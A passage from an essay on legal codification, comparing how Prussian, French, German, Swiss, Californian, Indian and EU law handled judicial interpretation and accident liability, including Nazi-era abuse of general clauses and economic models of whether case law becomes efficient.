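Leaving out the parties' names was sensible because it kept the commission from favouring a litigant it knew or liked. But the procedure made poor use of what judges learned. Under section 6 of the code's introduction, judges had to disregard the opinions of legal scholars and the earlier pronouncements of judges in future decisions. So a court that had carefully considered a case about oil on a shop floor could not pass its reasoning on to the next court with the same problem.

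The arrangement failed quickly. The commission had to issue volumes of supplementary rulings, and earlier decisions still influenced judges. In March 1798, less than four years after the code took effect, a royal order ended the duty to refer and required judges to interpret doubtful provisions themselves. The ban on precedent faded more slowly. In 1836 another royal order required Prussia's highest court to assemble its judges in plenary session before departing from a principle it had previously followed, which implied that earlier decisions carried some weight.

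The code's detailed rules lasted much longer. Officials began a full revision in 1817, but the effort failed, and legislators instead replaced the code piece by piece, including its criminal law in 1851 and most of its remaining private law in 1900. Meanwhile, as Hellwege describes, courts and scholars read the code in light of the Roman law it had abolished. Savigny had warned of something like this, though he and his followers helped bring it about. He dismissed the code as "slovenly work", and no university offered lectures on it until 1819, when he gave some himself.

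### Referral in Austria and France

Austria also required judges to refer their doubts to the sovereign, under the first part of a civil code that the emperor Joseph II enacted in 1787. The complete Austrian civil code of 1811 dropped this requirement. Under its section 7, which Lücke translates, a judge who cannot settle a case from the words or natural meaning of a statute must consider similar cases that other statutes settle, and the reasons behind those statutes. If he is still in doubt, he decides by natural legal principles, after carefully weighing the circumstances.

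The Austrian drafters kept some restrictions on judges. Under section 8, only the legislature can issue an interpretation that binds everyone, and under section 12, a judgment never has the force of law beyond the case it decides. Both provisions are still in force, but in practice lower courts follow the settled rulings of the Austrian Supreme Court. A formal ban on binding precedent seems to do little harm if judges may interpret the text and learn from each other's decisions.

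The French revolutionaries distrusted judges for much the same reasons as Frederick. A law of 1790 required courts to consult the legislature whenever they thought a statute needed interpreting. Later that year the revolutionaries set up a national court to annul judgments that violated the law. If it annulled two judgments in the same dispute and a third court still ruled the same way as the first two, the legislature had to decide what the statute meant.

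The drafters of the 1804 code expected less of a legal text. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, the best known of them, asked whether foresight could ever extend to things the mind cannot grasp. He concluded that a code should state broad principles and leave the particulars to judges and scholars. Article 4 reversed the old duty, so that a judge who refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or insufficient could face prosecution. Article 5 still forbade judges to lay down general rules. Referral after repeated annulments survived in some form until 1837, when a new law gave the national court the final decision.

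Referral made litigants wait while officials deliberated. It also failed in its own aim of giving people notice. Under the Prussian code's provisions on timing, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, new laws did not apply to past events, but an official clarification of an old law governed every case that was still undecided. The commission was in effect acting as a court in those cases, and although it published its answers, it never heard the witnesses. The shopkeeper with oil on his floor would have learned what "wet" meant after the customer fell, just as he would have under case law.

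### A list of protected interests

Germany's national civil code, in force since 1900, has never banned interpretation, and its main provision on negligence is a few lines long. Under section 823(1), a person who unlawfully injures the "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right" of someone else, whether intentionally or negligently, must pay for the resulting damage. The drafters rejected the French alternative, a general clause that makes people pay for any damage they cause through fault, because they thought it left too much to judges.

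Other provisions widen the protection somewhat. Section 823(2) imposes liability on people who break a statute meant to protect others, and section 826 on those who intentionally cause harm in a way that offends good morals. But someone who carelessly caused a purely financial loss usually owed nothing. The list omitted privacy and reputation, although a victim of criminal insult or defamation could use section 823(2). It also left unclear when failing to act counted as injuring someone.

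The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, faced that uncertainty in 1902, after a rotten tree on a public road fell and damaged a building. The code had a special provision on collapsing buildings but none on trees, so one could argue that the drafters had excused the owners of everything except buildings. The court instead treated the provision as one example of a wider principle that people must prevent their property from causing damage as far as reasonable consideration for others requires. In 1903 it applied the principle to slippery public steps that nobody had gritted. German courts built on these decisions to develop general safety duties, which require anyone who creates or controls a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. Cardozo generalised in a similar way from cases on poison, scaffolds and urns, but without a code to work from.

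The court extended the list itself in 1904. A manufacturer had stopped producing a jute fabric because competitors claimed a registered right over it, and the registration turned out to be invalid. The loss was purely financial, but the court held that an established and operating business could count as "another right". Since almost any commercial loss harms a business, later judges had to keep this idea from making the list's limits meaningless, so they required an interference aimed at the business as such.

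Two decisions about power cuts show the results. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice, the Reichsgericht's successor in West Germany, rejected a claim by a factory that had stopped work because a digger had cut its electricity cable. In 1964 it allowed a claim by a poultry farm where a power cut had spoiled the eggs in an incubator, because the eggs were property, unlike the factory's lost production. The main argument for this line is that one severed cable can interrupt hundreds of businesses. But a judge who asked only whether the defendant had taken reasonable care would see no difference between the cases.

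The Federal Court of Justice made the boldest extension in 1954, when it derived a general right of personality from the guarantees of dignity and free development in the 1949 constitution. A newspaper had criticised a bank founded by Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's former economics minister. Schacht's lawyer wrote on his behalf to demand a correction, and the newspaper cut the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, as though the lawyer were a private admirer. The court held that this violated Schacht's lawyer's right of personality. Four years later it awarded 10,000 marks to an amateur showjumper whose picture a company had used without permission to advertise a potency remedy.

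The showjumper's award is harder to defend as interpretation. Judges could add to the list under the words "another right", but a different section of the code allowed money for non-financial harm only in cases specified by statute, and no statute covered this one. The Federal Constitutional Court still approved the practice in 1973, in a dispute over an invented interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. By then German judges were openly adding to the written law, which is what Frederick had tried to prevent with his order of 1780.

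Courts added some of the rigidity in this area themselves. The word "health" has been in section 823 since 1900, but for decades courts restricted claims by people who became mentally ill after something terrible happened to a close relative. The illness had to be medically recognisable and also go beyond what relatives usually suffer in such circumstances. The Federal Court of Justice dropped the second condition in December 2022, in a claim by the father of a girl whom the defendant had sexually abused. A psychological disorder that a doctor would classify as an illness is now an injury to health, even if most parents would have reacted in the same way.

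### An offence missing from the Indian Penal Code

Judges were less able to repair the Indian Penal Code, which the colonial legislature enacted in 1860. Thomas Babington Macaulay and his fellow commissioners had included an offence of causing death by a rash or negligent act in their 1837 draft, but the enacted version omitted it. When the code took effect in 1862, a cart driver who carelessly broke someone's leg could go to prison for up to two years under a provision on grievous hurt, but there was no specific offence for carelessly killing someone if the conduct did not amount to culpable homicide.

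English judges had made negligent killing a form of manslaughter through their own decisions. Judges in India could not do the same, because under the code they applied, only a legislature could create an offence. The legislature filled the gap in 1870 by adding section 304A, which punished causing death by a rash or negligent act with up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

That maximum stayed the same for more than 150 years, through the arrival of the motor car and Indian independence. Judges could adjust the rest of the section through interpretation. In 2005 the Supreme Court of India held that a doctor's negligence had to be gross before it became a crime, although section 304A did not contain the word "gross". But judges could not raise the two-year maximum. In 2015, in a case about two people killed on the road, the Supreme Court could only ask lawmakers to reconsider the sentence.

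India replaced the whole code on 1 July 2024. The new one allows up to five years in prison for causing death by negligence, but keeps a two-year maximum for doctors carrying out medical procedures. It also allows up to ten years if a careless driver kills someone and flees without reporting it. Truck drivers went on strike against that provision in January 2024, and the government left it out when it brought the rest of the code into force. The drivers were able to object before anyone had gone to prison under the provision, a chance that defendants in a leading case do not get.

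### The European Union's product liability directives

A 1985 directive required the member states of what is now the European Union to change their laws so that producers were liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. It defined a product as any movable thing, including electricity, but excluded unprocessed farm products until 1999, when legislators added them after the BSE crisis in cattle. Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether software counted as a product. The directive covered death and personal injury, and damage to private property above 500 European currency units.

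Member states could not improve on these terms. France allowed claims for smaller amounts of property damage, and in 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that this broke European law, because the directive was supposed to make the rules uniform. Thibaut would probably have approved of the uniformity, but it prevented a national legislature from correcting a mistake on its own. Injured people could still sue for negligence under national law.

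The Court was also cautious about the word "product". An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held in 2021 that inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

The European Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022, and legislators adopted it in October 2024. It expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also extends compensation to medically recognised damage to psychological health and to the loss of data not used for professional purposes, and it removes the threshold for property damage. Member states must have their own laws in place by 9 December 2026, and the new rules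 apply only to products that reach the market after that date. If a program sold before then injures someone in 2028, the old definition still applies to the claim.

### What the codifiers can say for themselves

A defender of codes could find some support in the European example. Software companies have had about two years to read the new definition, insure themselves and change their products. The newspaper that cut the lawyer's letter, by contrast, learned about the right of personality when it lost the case that created it. Legislatures also make changes in public, and they can consult people who would never be parties to a lawsuit. Hellwege describes how even Prussia's drafters published their text in stages from 1784 to 1788 and invited comments from experts and the general public.

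But detail gives notice only if people can find the relevant provision. The Prussian code allowed almost nobody to plead ignorance of a published law, yet in 1793 Svarez had to help write a separate guide to tell ordinary Prussians what the code contained. Amending a code openly can also be very slow. The new directive will first apply to products more than four years after the Commission proposed it, whereas Judge Conway took seven months from the filing of Garcia's suit to rule on whether a chatbot app was a product. However, the directive will govern trade across the European Union, which no trial judge's opinion can do.

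Prussia's experience is close to an experiment on the bans. The order of 1798 ended the duty to refer but left the code's thousands of detailed provisions as they were. Courts then worked with those provisions for another century, until legislators had replaced most of them. So the detail was a nuisance that judges could manage, but the ban on interpretation had made the system unworkable. Similarly, nobody has rewritten the list in section 823 since 1900, but it protects far more than it did then because judges were free to decide what "another right" meant. Prohibitions also contributed to the delays in India and Europe. Indian judges could not create offences, because people should not go to prison under a rule nobody had announced, and France could not depart from the directive.

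Writing the law down causes some rigidity even where judges are free to interpret it. They still have to reach their results through its wording, which is why the poultry farm recovered its loss and the factory did not. Judges can interpret words such as "negligent" and "health", but they can do little with a number except apply it, whether it is a two-year sentence, a 500-unit threshold or a rule that shops must mark wet floors within two minutes. The same is true of every term in a formal specification with a closed vocabulary. A legislature that wants precision therefore has to plan to revise its laws.

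## Codes that leave room for courts

Legislators can also write a code that courts can develop without an amendment. They can include a general clause, a provision so broad that courts have to supply most of its content, or tell judges how to decide when the code has no answer. They can also declare that the code continues the earlier law, which lets judges keep developing its provisions as they developed the decisions behind them. The standard examples are France, Switzerland and California. In France and California, courts profoundly changed accident law while the relevant words of the code stayed the same.

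### Fault and things in the French code

Article 1382 of the French code of 1804 is the general clause on fault that Germany's drafters later rejected. Its single sentence requires anyone whose fault causes damage to someone else to compensate for it, but does not define fault. In 1970 the Cour de cassation, the national court the revolutionaries had set up to annul judgments, accepted a factory's claim for production lost when a contractor cut its gas main. A similar claim had failed in Germany in 1958.

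The bigger change came from article 1384. Its opening words made people responsible for damage caused by persons they must answer for and by things in their keeping. The drafters seem to have meant this to introduce the provisions that followed, on parents, employers, animals and collapsing buildings, and for most of the nineteenth century lawyers read it that way. Anyone injured by a machine therefore had to prove fault under article 1382. Workers often could not, because when a hidden defect caused the injury, either nobody was at fault or the fault could not be proved.

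In 1896 the Cour de cassation gave the phrase about things a meaning of its own. A boiler tube on a steam tug had burst because of a bad weld, and the explosion killed a mechanic called Teffaine. The court held the tug's owner liable and said he could not escape liability by proving that the manufacturer was to blame or that nobody could have seen the defect. Two years later the legislature created a separate compensation scheme for accidents at work, and the Teffaine decision might have had little further importance if cars had not arrived.

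In April 1925 a lorry belonging to a company in Belfort knocked down and injured a girl called Lise Jand'heur. Some lower courts had been limiting article 1384 to things that did harm on their own, such as an exploding boiler, which excluded a lorry with a driver. In 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation rejected that distinction and held that the keeper of a thing that causes damage is liable unless he proves that the cause was an event he could neither foresee nor prevent, or something else outside his responsibility. Proving that he took every care is not a defence. The thing need not be defective either, because liability depends on keeping it. The French court thus avoided the difficulty New York's judges had in deciding which products were dangerous.

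A keeper could still ask for lower damages if the victim had been careless. The Cour de cassation stopped that too in 1982, in a case about two pedestrians hit by a car. Many lawyers took the ruling as an attempt to force the legislature to act, and in July 1985 it passed a law giving traffic accidents their own rules. An injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger now recovers in full for bodily injury unless her own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70 recover unless they deliberately sought the injury. A driver's own fault can still reduce what he receives. In 1987 the court resumed reducing damages for careless victims in other cases under article 1384.

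A reorganisation of the code in 2016 turned article 1382 into article 1240 and article 1384 into article 1242, with their key sentences unchanged. So French law requires people to pay for harm they cause by fault and, two articles later, for much harm they cause without it. Nobody could have predicted this liability without fault from the text of 1804, and Bentham could fairly have objected that the first lorry owners had no warning of it. But when the courts' rules on traffic became unsatisfactory, the legislature could replace them without changing the code's broad sentences.

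### Deciding when the law is silent

In the *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* (1801), Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues observed that a code stays fixed while people keep creating new situations, so even a code that looks complete immediately meets "thousands of unexpected questions". They also thought no code could anticipate every case and still be understood by the humblest citizen. Svarez's guide for ordinary Prussians, published eight years earlier, gives this second claim some support, since it suggests these readers needed help understanding their code.

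Portalis and colleagues wanted judges to make law in civil cases, but not in criminal cases, where they wanted specific statutes. Their best argument is about cases where a judge finds no law. If no statute forbids what the accused did, he goes free. But when two neighbours claim the same strip of land, someone has to decide who gets it. If the judge refuses, the dispute continues and the stronger neighbour probably keeps the land. The same distinction between criminal and civil law stopped Indian judges from creating an offence of negligent killing.

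They also opposed the referrals to the legislature that the law of 1790 had required. Referrals caused delay, and a law made for a dispute already under way would apply retroactively and could be suspected of bias. They accepted that judges would have some arbitrary power, but preferred it to the legislature's because a higher court could overturn a bad decision, whereas the legislature answered to nobody.

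Article 4 of the code therefore obliged judges to decide but gave them no method. The drafters had expected judges to turn to custom and then to equity, meaning a return to natural law, with the help of earlier decisions and scholarly writing. The first article of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) is more exact. A court applies the code to every question that its wording or interpretation answers. If the code has no answer, the court applies customary law. If there is no custom either, it decides "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator". Throughout, it must follow established scholarship and case law.

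Suppose a delivery robot stops on a narrow pavement, a blind pedestrian falls over it, and no provision or custom covers the case. A Swiss judge must formulate a rule she would be willing to enact for delivery robots in general, including those that stop for good reasons, and then apply it, rather than ask only whether this pedestrian deserves compensation. This is a sensible precaution against the distortion that worried Schauer, but she still lacks a legislature's information about how often robots block pavements. Her rule binds only the parties at first, but if other courts agree with it, it becomes part of the established case law that later judges must follow. Courts can therefore learn from one another's decisions, which Prussia's code had tried to forbid.

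An instruction of this kind, like the plan of Field's commissioners to decide unforeseen cases by analogy, helps only where the code has a gap, so it does not meet Carter's objection. A Swiss judge who wanted to avoid a badly fitting rule would need another ground, such as the purpose of the statute. Whether there is a gap can also be a matter of judgement, as it was in the German case of the rotten tree.

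### A collision on Alvarado Street

An instructive case on continuation clauses is *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), decided by the Supreme Court of California. In 1968, Nga Li was turning left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street when a Yellow Cab came through the junction on a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found that the cab driver had been going too fast and that Li had turned when an oncoming car was dangerously close. Because both had been negligent, Li recovered no damages.

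That result followed from the doctrine of contributory negligence, which lawyers usually trace to an English decision of 1809. A person whose carelessness helped cause her injury could not recover anything, even if the defendant had been far more careless. Courts had softened the doctrine with an exception called last clear chance, which let the victim recover everything if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident and carelessly missed it. Neither the doctrine nor the exception divided the loss between the parties. By 1975, 25 states had replaced the doctrine by statute with some form of comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's damages according to her share of the fault.

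California's difficulty was section 1714 of its civil code, which the legislature had enacted in 1872 and had not amended since. It made people responsible for injuries they caused by a lack of ordinary care, "except so far as" the injured person had brought the injury on himself, wilfully or by his own lack of ordinary care. Yellow Cab argued that these words had made contributory negligence a statutory rule, which only the legislature could change, rather than a judge-made doctrine that a court could change. The company could point to a century of unanimous decisions by the same court, and the court itself listed ten bills introduced between 1971 and 1974 that had failed to change the rule.

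Li's lawyers argued that the code had never contained the rule. They said that "except so far as" in section 1714 means "except to the extent that", so the section had required courts to divide the loss since 1872 and the courts had been misreading it. The Supreme Court of California admitted that a modern reader would get this impression from the wording. Field's draft for New York, from which California copied most of the section, had said "unless", and somebody had changed it to "except so far as".

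The court nevertheless rejected Li's reading on historical grounds. The commissioners who prepared the code had added a note to section 1714 that cited the French and Louisiana codes, said the section changed the existing law, and cited three cases. Li's side took the note to mean that California was leaving the common law for a European system of dividing losses. But neither France nor Louisiana divided losses that way in 1872, and Field's own note had cited the same two codes to support his basic rule on negligence. Of the three cases, one stated New York's strict version of contributory negligence, and the other two were English decisions on last clear chance. The court concluded that the legislature had meant to keep contributory negligence and add last clear chance as an exception.

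This seemed to decide the case for Yellow Cab, but the court then asked whether the legislature had also meant to stop judges from developing the law further. It held that the legislature had not. The code was very short, and lawyers had at first disagreed about whether it was supposed to replace the common law or supplement it. John Norton Pomeroy, a law professor, wrote a series of articles treating the code as a continuation of the common law, and the courts adopted his view. By 1920 the same court had called the code "incomplete and partial". Section 4 of the code also required judges to interpret it liberally so as to promote justice. Under section 5, provisions substantially the same as the common law were to be treated as continuations of it, "and not as new enactments".

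Judges had already used this freedom with section 1714. The section mentions only injuries caused by a lack of care, yet courts had developed detailed rules on who owes a duty to whom and which consequences are too remote. The court saw no reason to treat the part about the victim differently. It quoted Arvo Van Alstyne, a historian of the code, who wrote in 1954 that the code had not held back the law as its critics had predicted, and who credited its general wording and Pomeroy's articles. California had enacted the code that Carter defeated in New York, and California's courts had read it in the way least likely to cause the problems he feared.

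The court replaced contributory negligence with what it called pure comparative negligence. If a victim's loss is D and her share of the fault is f, she recovers

D × (1 − f).

If Li had lost $10,000 and bore 40 per cent of the fault, she would receive $6,000. With 70 per cent of the fault, she would receive $3,000. The court rejected the system used by most of the reforming states, in which victims received nothing if their fault equalled the defendant's or, in some states, exceeded it. A victim with 49 per cent of the fault might then receive $5,100 and one with 50 per cent nothing, and in Wisconsin this had led to many appeals over that one percentage point. The court did not decide how the new rule would work with several defendants or with wilful misconduct, because Li's case involved neither. It applied the rule to her case and to all others in which the trial had not yet begun.

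### What the words of section 1714 settled

Justice William Clark dissented, joined by one colleague. He pointed out that the majority had identified what the 1872 legislature intended and then refused to follow it, which he called "amendment by judicial fiat". He accepted that the legislature had left judges to work out the details of contributory negligence, but not that they could abolish it. He also thought the court was badly placed to choose a replacement, because it had no means of investigating the competing systems and had considered only two of them.

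The wording made clear that careless people are responsible for the injuries they cause and that a victim's own carelessness counts against her. The majority treated these as the principles behind the section, and a court that ignored either would have contradicted the text. But the text left open how heavily the victim's carelessness counts. By 1975 lawyers had read the same few words as barring recovery completely, as barring it with an exception for last clear chance, and as dividing the loss.

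Section 5 did not settle who could choose between these readings either. A code that continues the common law might continue its content as it stood in 1872, or it might continue the judges' power to change that content. The second view is more plausible for a code this brief, but it comes from Pomeroy and later judges more than from the code's text. Section 5 also covers only provisions substantially the same as the earlier law, and the commissioners had described section 1714 as a change. The majority could have replied more directly that California's court had already rejected New York's strict rule in 1869, so section 1714 changed little in California.

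Clark's strongest evidence was that the majority, almost in passing, abolished last clear chance, which by the majority's own account was the one feature the legislature had deliberately added. The majority explained that legislators had wanted a more humane rule and had used the only means of softening it available to them. In the 1869 decision, the court had said that it barred careless victims from recovering solely because it had no way to measure each side's share of the blame. By 1975 half the states were measuring it. This is a good argument for the change, but it would also justify many others, because a judge can describe the purpose of almost any statute broadly enough to cover the result she prefers.

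The legislature could still respond. To show how section 1714 had developed, the majority had cited several decisions, including one from 1971 that made a bar liable for injuries caused by a drunken customer. In 1978 legislators amended the section to reverse that decision and two later ones that had extended it, but they left comparative negligence in place.

### Openness has no direction of its own

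Open wording can lead to worse law as well as better. Most commentators in 1975 favoured comparative negligence, but nothing in section 1714 required the court to move in that direction, and German law provides a much worse example. Section 138 of the German civil code voids transactions that offend good morals, and section 242 requires people to perform their obligations in good faith. Both are general clauses. In *Die Flucht in die Generalklauseln* ("The Flight into General Clauses"), published in 1933 but written before Hitler took power, Justus Wilhelm Hedemann warned that lawyers were relying on such provisions too readily. He thought this would make legal thinking soft, the law uncertain and judges arbitrary.

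Hedemann did not hold to the warning. Anstötz (2023) points out in *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung* that he later had no objection when jurists used general clauses to remake the law on National Socialist lines. Haferkamp, in *On the German History of Method in Civil Law in Five Systems*, describes him in 1941 working on a "People's Code" and recommending guiding principles that would specify which values judges should apply.

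Bernd Rüthers's 1968 book *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation") studies how German courts and scholars reinterpreted private law under National Socialism. His later essay *Methodenerfahrungen der Rechtswissenschaft im Nationalsozialismus* (Rüthers, 1987) explains why the regime needed their help. The regime could not write a complete set of new statutes quickly, and its leaders despised lawyers and cared little about legal questions that did not affect their power. The text of the civil code hardly changed, apart from the parts on family and inheritance. Judges and professors gave it new content instead, and Rüthers calls general clauses the gateways through which a new ideology enters. In 1936 the Reichsgericht declared that "good morals" now took its meaning from the popular feeling that had prevailed since 1933, which it equated with the National Socialist worldview.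 Tauchen adds that many new general clauses appeared after 1933, and that the National Socialists wanted to change the law by interpretation because doing so preserved an appearance of legality.

Precise provisions did not reliably stop these judges either. In August 1935, about three weeks before the Nuremberg laws banned such marriages, a court in Königsberg had to decide whether a Jewish and a non-Jewish German could marry. The civil code specified the obstacles to a marriage, but the court said that it did not even need to discuss them, because the code's provisions applied only to marriages that suited the racial order of the people. Anstötz also describes principles that leading jurists announced in January 1936. Judges were not to apply a statute from before 1933 if doing so would outrage "healthy popular feeling", but they could not refuse to apply the regime's own statutes on that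 ground.

A pension case suggests that the wording still made some difference, at least for a time. In 1940 the Reich Labour Court held that the words and purpose of a November 1938 decree excluding Jews from economic life did not allow an employer to cut the pension of a Jewish employee who had retired before the decree came into force. But the court left open whether popular feeling might justify cutting a pension in a few exceptional cases, and Rüthers found that these exceptions increasingly became the rule.

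Judges could thus pervert the law without general clauses, but the clauses made it easier. The Königsberg judges had to disregard the code openly, whereas a judge who struck down a contract under section 138 could claim to be applying it. East Germany kept the same civil code for its first decades, and its dictatorship also managed without much interpretive theory. Haferkamp writes that the state relied on controlling the judges directly.

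### What can restrain an interpreter

General clauses need safeguards from outside the code, including the three their defenders usually cite: published reasons, the right to appeal, and constitutional limits on what judges may read into a clause. Published reasons expose a bad argument only if readers are free to attack it. When the Königsberg decision was published, the main law journals were already promoting the new doctrine, so publication mostly helped other judges copy it. An appeal helps only if the higher court is better, and in 1936 the highest civil court was announcing the new meaning of good morals. Rüthers describes how the state also removed political opponents from office, used promotions to influence judges and sent them written guidance.

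A constitutional limit worked after the war because an independent court enforced it. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies sued Lüth, and a Hamburg court ordered him to stop, ruling that his appeal offended good morals under section 826. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that judges must interpret such general clauses in light of the constitution's basic rights, in this case freedom of speech. It called the clauses "breaching points" through which those rights enter private law. A jurist had used the same term in 1933 for the points where National Socialist ideas would enter private law.

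Rüthers regards adapting old law to new facts as a permanent task and judge-made law as a necessary part of any system with courts, and he does not conclude that legislatures should stop writing general clauses. He wants judges to say openly which values they are applying, because an appeal to the "spirit" of the law usually reveals only the values of the person making it. But he relies most on the separation of powers and on courts' duty to obey statutes. That order of importance seems right, because the judges in Königsberg were open about their values and candour would have done little to restrain them.

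### Someone to decide and something to decide

A code can adapt without amendment if it says who may interpret it and leaves them something to decide. Prussia's commission could not keep up with questions about doubtful words, and India's two-year maximum left judges nothing to interpret. The Swiss code meets both conditions in a single article, which tells the court when to make a rule. California's code met them with the phrase "ordinary care" and two sections on how to read the code, although the judges' authority was not generally accepted until Pomeroy argued for it.

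The German code also met both conditions in 1936. Anyone drafting an open provision therefore also has to ask who can correct the interpreter. The legislature corrected the courts in France in 1985 and in California in 1978, and a constitutional court corrected the Hamburg judges.

An engineer could build the same arrangement into the specification for the grocery's cleaning robot. Instead of a fixed rule about signs, the formula could contain a term for adequate warning, and the specification could name a safety board to define the term and an authority that can overrule the board. Leaving the term open without naming anyone to define it would be worse than using a fixed rule, because whoever configured the robot would then define it, and that might well be the shop's own contractor.

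## Whether case law improves, in theory and in the record

Courts can develop an open standard of care, but the German decisions of the 1930s show that they can also make the law worse. Since the 1970s, economists have looked for reasons why case law might still tend to improve. They usually judge a rule by its efficiency. In accident law, an efficient rule leads people to act in ways that minimize the combined cost of precautions and accidents, which is also the goal of Learned Hand's formula for negligence. This test is narrow because it ignores who bears the cost, but it defines "improvement" precisely enough to check.

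Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor and later a federal appeals judge, argued in 1973 that judges tend to choose efficient rules. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately proposed a mechanism that would produce efficient rules even if judges did not aim for them.

### Why bad rules might reach court more often

An inefficient rule causes larger losses than an efficient one, so the people who bear those losses have more reason to challenge it. Judges therefore get more chances to replace inefficient rules, and efficient rules should last longer even if judges decide every challenge at random.

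Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus “Natural” Selection of Legal Rules*, sets out a simple version of the argument. Suppose every state follows either an efficient rule E or an inefficient rule I. In any decade, someone challenges E with probability a_E and I with probability a_I. A judge who hears a challenge replaces E with probability p_E and I with probability p_I. The mix of rules stops changing when as many states abandon E as adopt it, and the share of states with the efficient rule is then

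s = a_I p_I / (a_I p_I + a_E p_E).

If people challenge the bad rule in 30 per cent of states each decade and the good rule in 10 per cent, and judges choose between the rules at random, s is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75 per cent. Litigation improves the law, but a quarter of the states still have the bad rule at any given time because random decisions also replace good rules. If judges instead prefer the bad rule, and replace it in only 20 per cent of challenges while replacing the good rule in 60 per cent, s falls to 50 per cent and their bias exactly cancels the effect of litigation. Miceli also shows that respect for precedent slows the process without changing the final value of s, provided that judges sometimes depart from precedent.

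Miceli applies this to American negligence law. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that nineteenth-century judges adopted negligence to help industry, because the earlier law made businesses pay for accidents even when they had been careful. Miceli suggests that negligence outlasted this bias because it is efficient. That may be true, but almost any lasting rule could be explained this way, by saying that bias led judges to adopt it and efficiency kept it in place.

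The mechanism also requires that the people a rule harms be able to sue, which the residents of a smoggy city generally cannot. In a later survey, Rubin reports a deeper objection by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She argues that existing rules affect which disputes arise, so judges see a biased sample and cannot find efficient rules even if they want to. If courts require grocers to check their floors every half hour and all of them comply, no court will hear about a grocer who checked hourly, and nobody will have a chance to prove that hourly checks are enough. Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, complains that Priest and Rubin concentrate on litigants' demand for new rules and neglect the conditions under which courts supply them.

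### Judges who learn

Other models give judges a larger role. Some economists had concluded that judges could never find the efficient level of care because they lacked the necessary information. Cooter, Kornhauser and Lane (1979), in *Liability Rules, Limited Information, and the Role of Precedent*, replied that judges need only enough information to tell whether to raise or lower the current standard. They modeled a series of decisions with differential equations, in which the speed at which the standard changes depends on its present level. The equations have a single stable equilibrium, which is the efficient level of care. Courts stop revising the standard only at that level, and they return to it if they overshoot.

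In the grocery example, hourly floor checks were worth their cost and half-hourly checks were not. A court that starts with no requirement therefore has a reason to demand hourly checks. If it demanded half-hourly ones by mistake, the next grocer could use the same figures to argue for a return to hourly checks.

Cooter and colleagues obtained their result by changing an assumption in earlier models. In their model, the care that litigants take affects what a court can learn but does not directly determine the standard. Hand likewise refused, in the tugboat case, to treat the usual practice of tug companies as sufficient. But the grocer who wants a return to hourly checks needs evidence about them, and Hadfield argues that such evidence may never reach a court.

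Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, model judges who have their own policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish precedents. Suppose an earlier court held shops liable for any spill left on the floor for more than ten minutes. A judge who sympathises with shops wants to rule for a grocer whose spill lasted fifteen. She can hold that the precedent does not apply to a shop that was checking its floors regularly. Her motive is bias, but the law now depends on another relevant fact, and later judges with the opposite sympathies can add facts of their own. The paper's main result, called the Cardozo theorem after the judge in the Buick case, is that on average the information judges add by distinguishing cases outweighs the harm done by their biases, although the law does not become fully efficient.

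Overruling does not have this advantage, because a judge who replaces a precedent also discards the information it contains. In a companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) find that when judges overrule, the law is unstable and rarely converges to efficiency. The Cardozo theorem also depends on judges distinguishing cases by facts that matter. If the grocer's judge had relied on the colour of the floor tiles, she would have complicated the law without improving it.

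### Settling on the wrong rule

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) presents a model in which the law can settle in the wrong place even though judges have no bias. The model has a single court that lasts forever and wants only efficient rules. Activities lie on a line from 0 to 1, and those below a threshold θ, which the court does not know, do more good than harm. When a case arrives, the court can investigate fully, at a cost C, and learn whether the activity is below θ. Or it can decide by analogy with earlier cases, which avoids this cost but causes a loss L if the answer is wrong.

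Suppose the activity is leaving a spill on the floor. The court has already established that five minutes is acceptable and forty is too long, and it thinks the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If a case halfway between those times arrives, a guess will be wrong half the time, so with L at $10,000, guessing costs $5,000 on average. If an investigation costs $4,000, the court should investigate. The same will be true of the case halfway across whatever gap remains, so the court gradually closes in on the right limit.

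But a $6,000 investigation is worth doing only if the answer will also prevent errors in later cases. At first it will, because many future spills will last between five and forty minutes. As the gap narrows, fewer cases fall inside it, and eventually another investigation would cost more than it could save. From then on, the court decides cases inside the remaining gap by analogy with the nearest precedent and keeps getting some of them wrong.

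A court that behaves this way may also treat identical cases differently. It might excuse a twelve-minute spill because twelve is close to five. If it later investigates a fourteen-minute spill and finds it too long, it may not excuse the next twelve-minute spill. Baker and Mezzetti see this inconsistency as a consequence of learning, though lawyers usually regard it as unfair.

They assume, generously to courts, that investigations always give the right answer, cases arrive at random and θ never changes. Even then, stable law may not be good, since judges may have stopped revising it only because further inquiry would take too many resources. A settled legal standard copied into a formal specification may therefore be flawed.

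### Thirty-five years of construction disputes

Few researchers have checked these theories against a large set of decisions. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did so for the American economic loss rule, which bars people from suing in tort (the part of the law that includes negligence) for a purely financial loss. Suppose a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in rain. The owner can sue him in tort if the rain ruins her furniture, but not for the cost of installing the windows again, though she may have a claim for that under her contract with him. German courts drew much the same line between the factory and the poultry farm.

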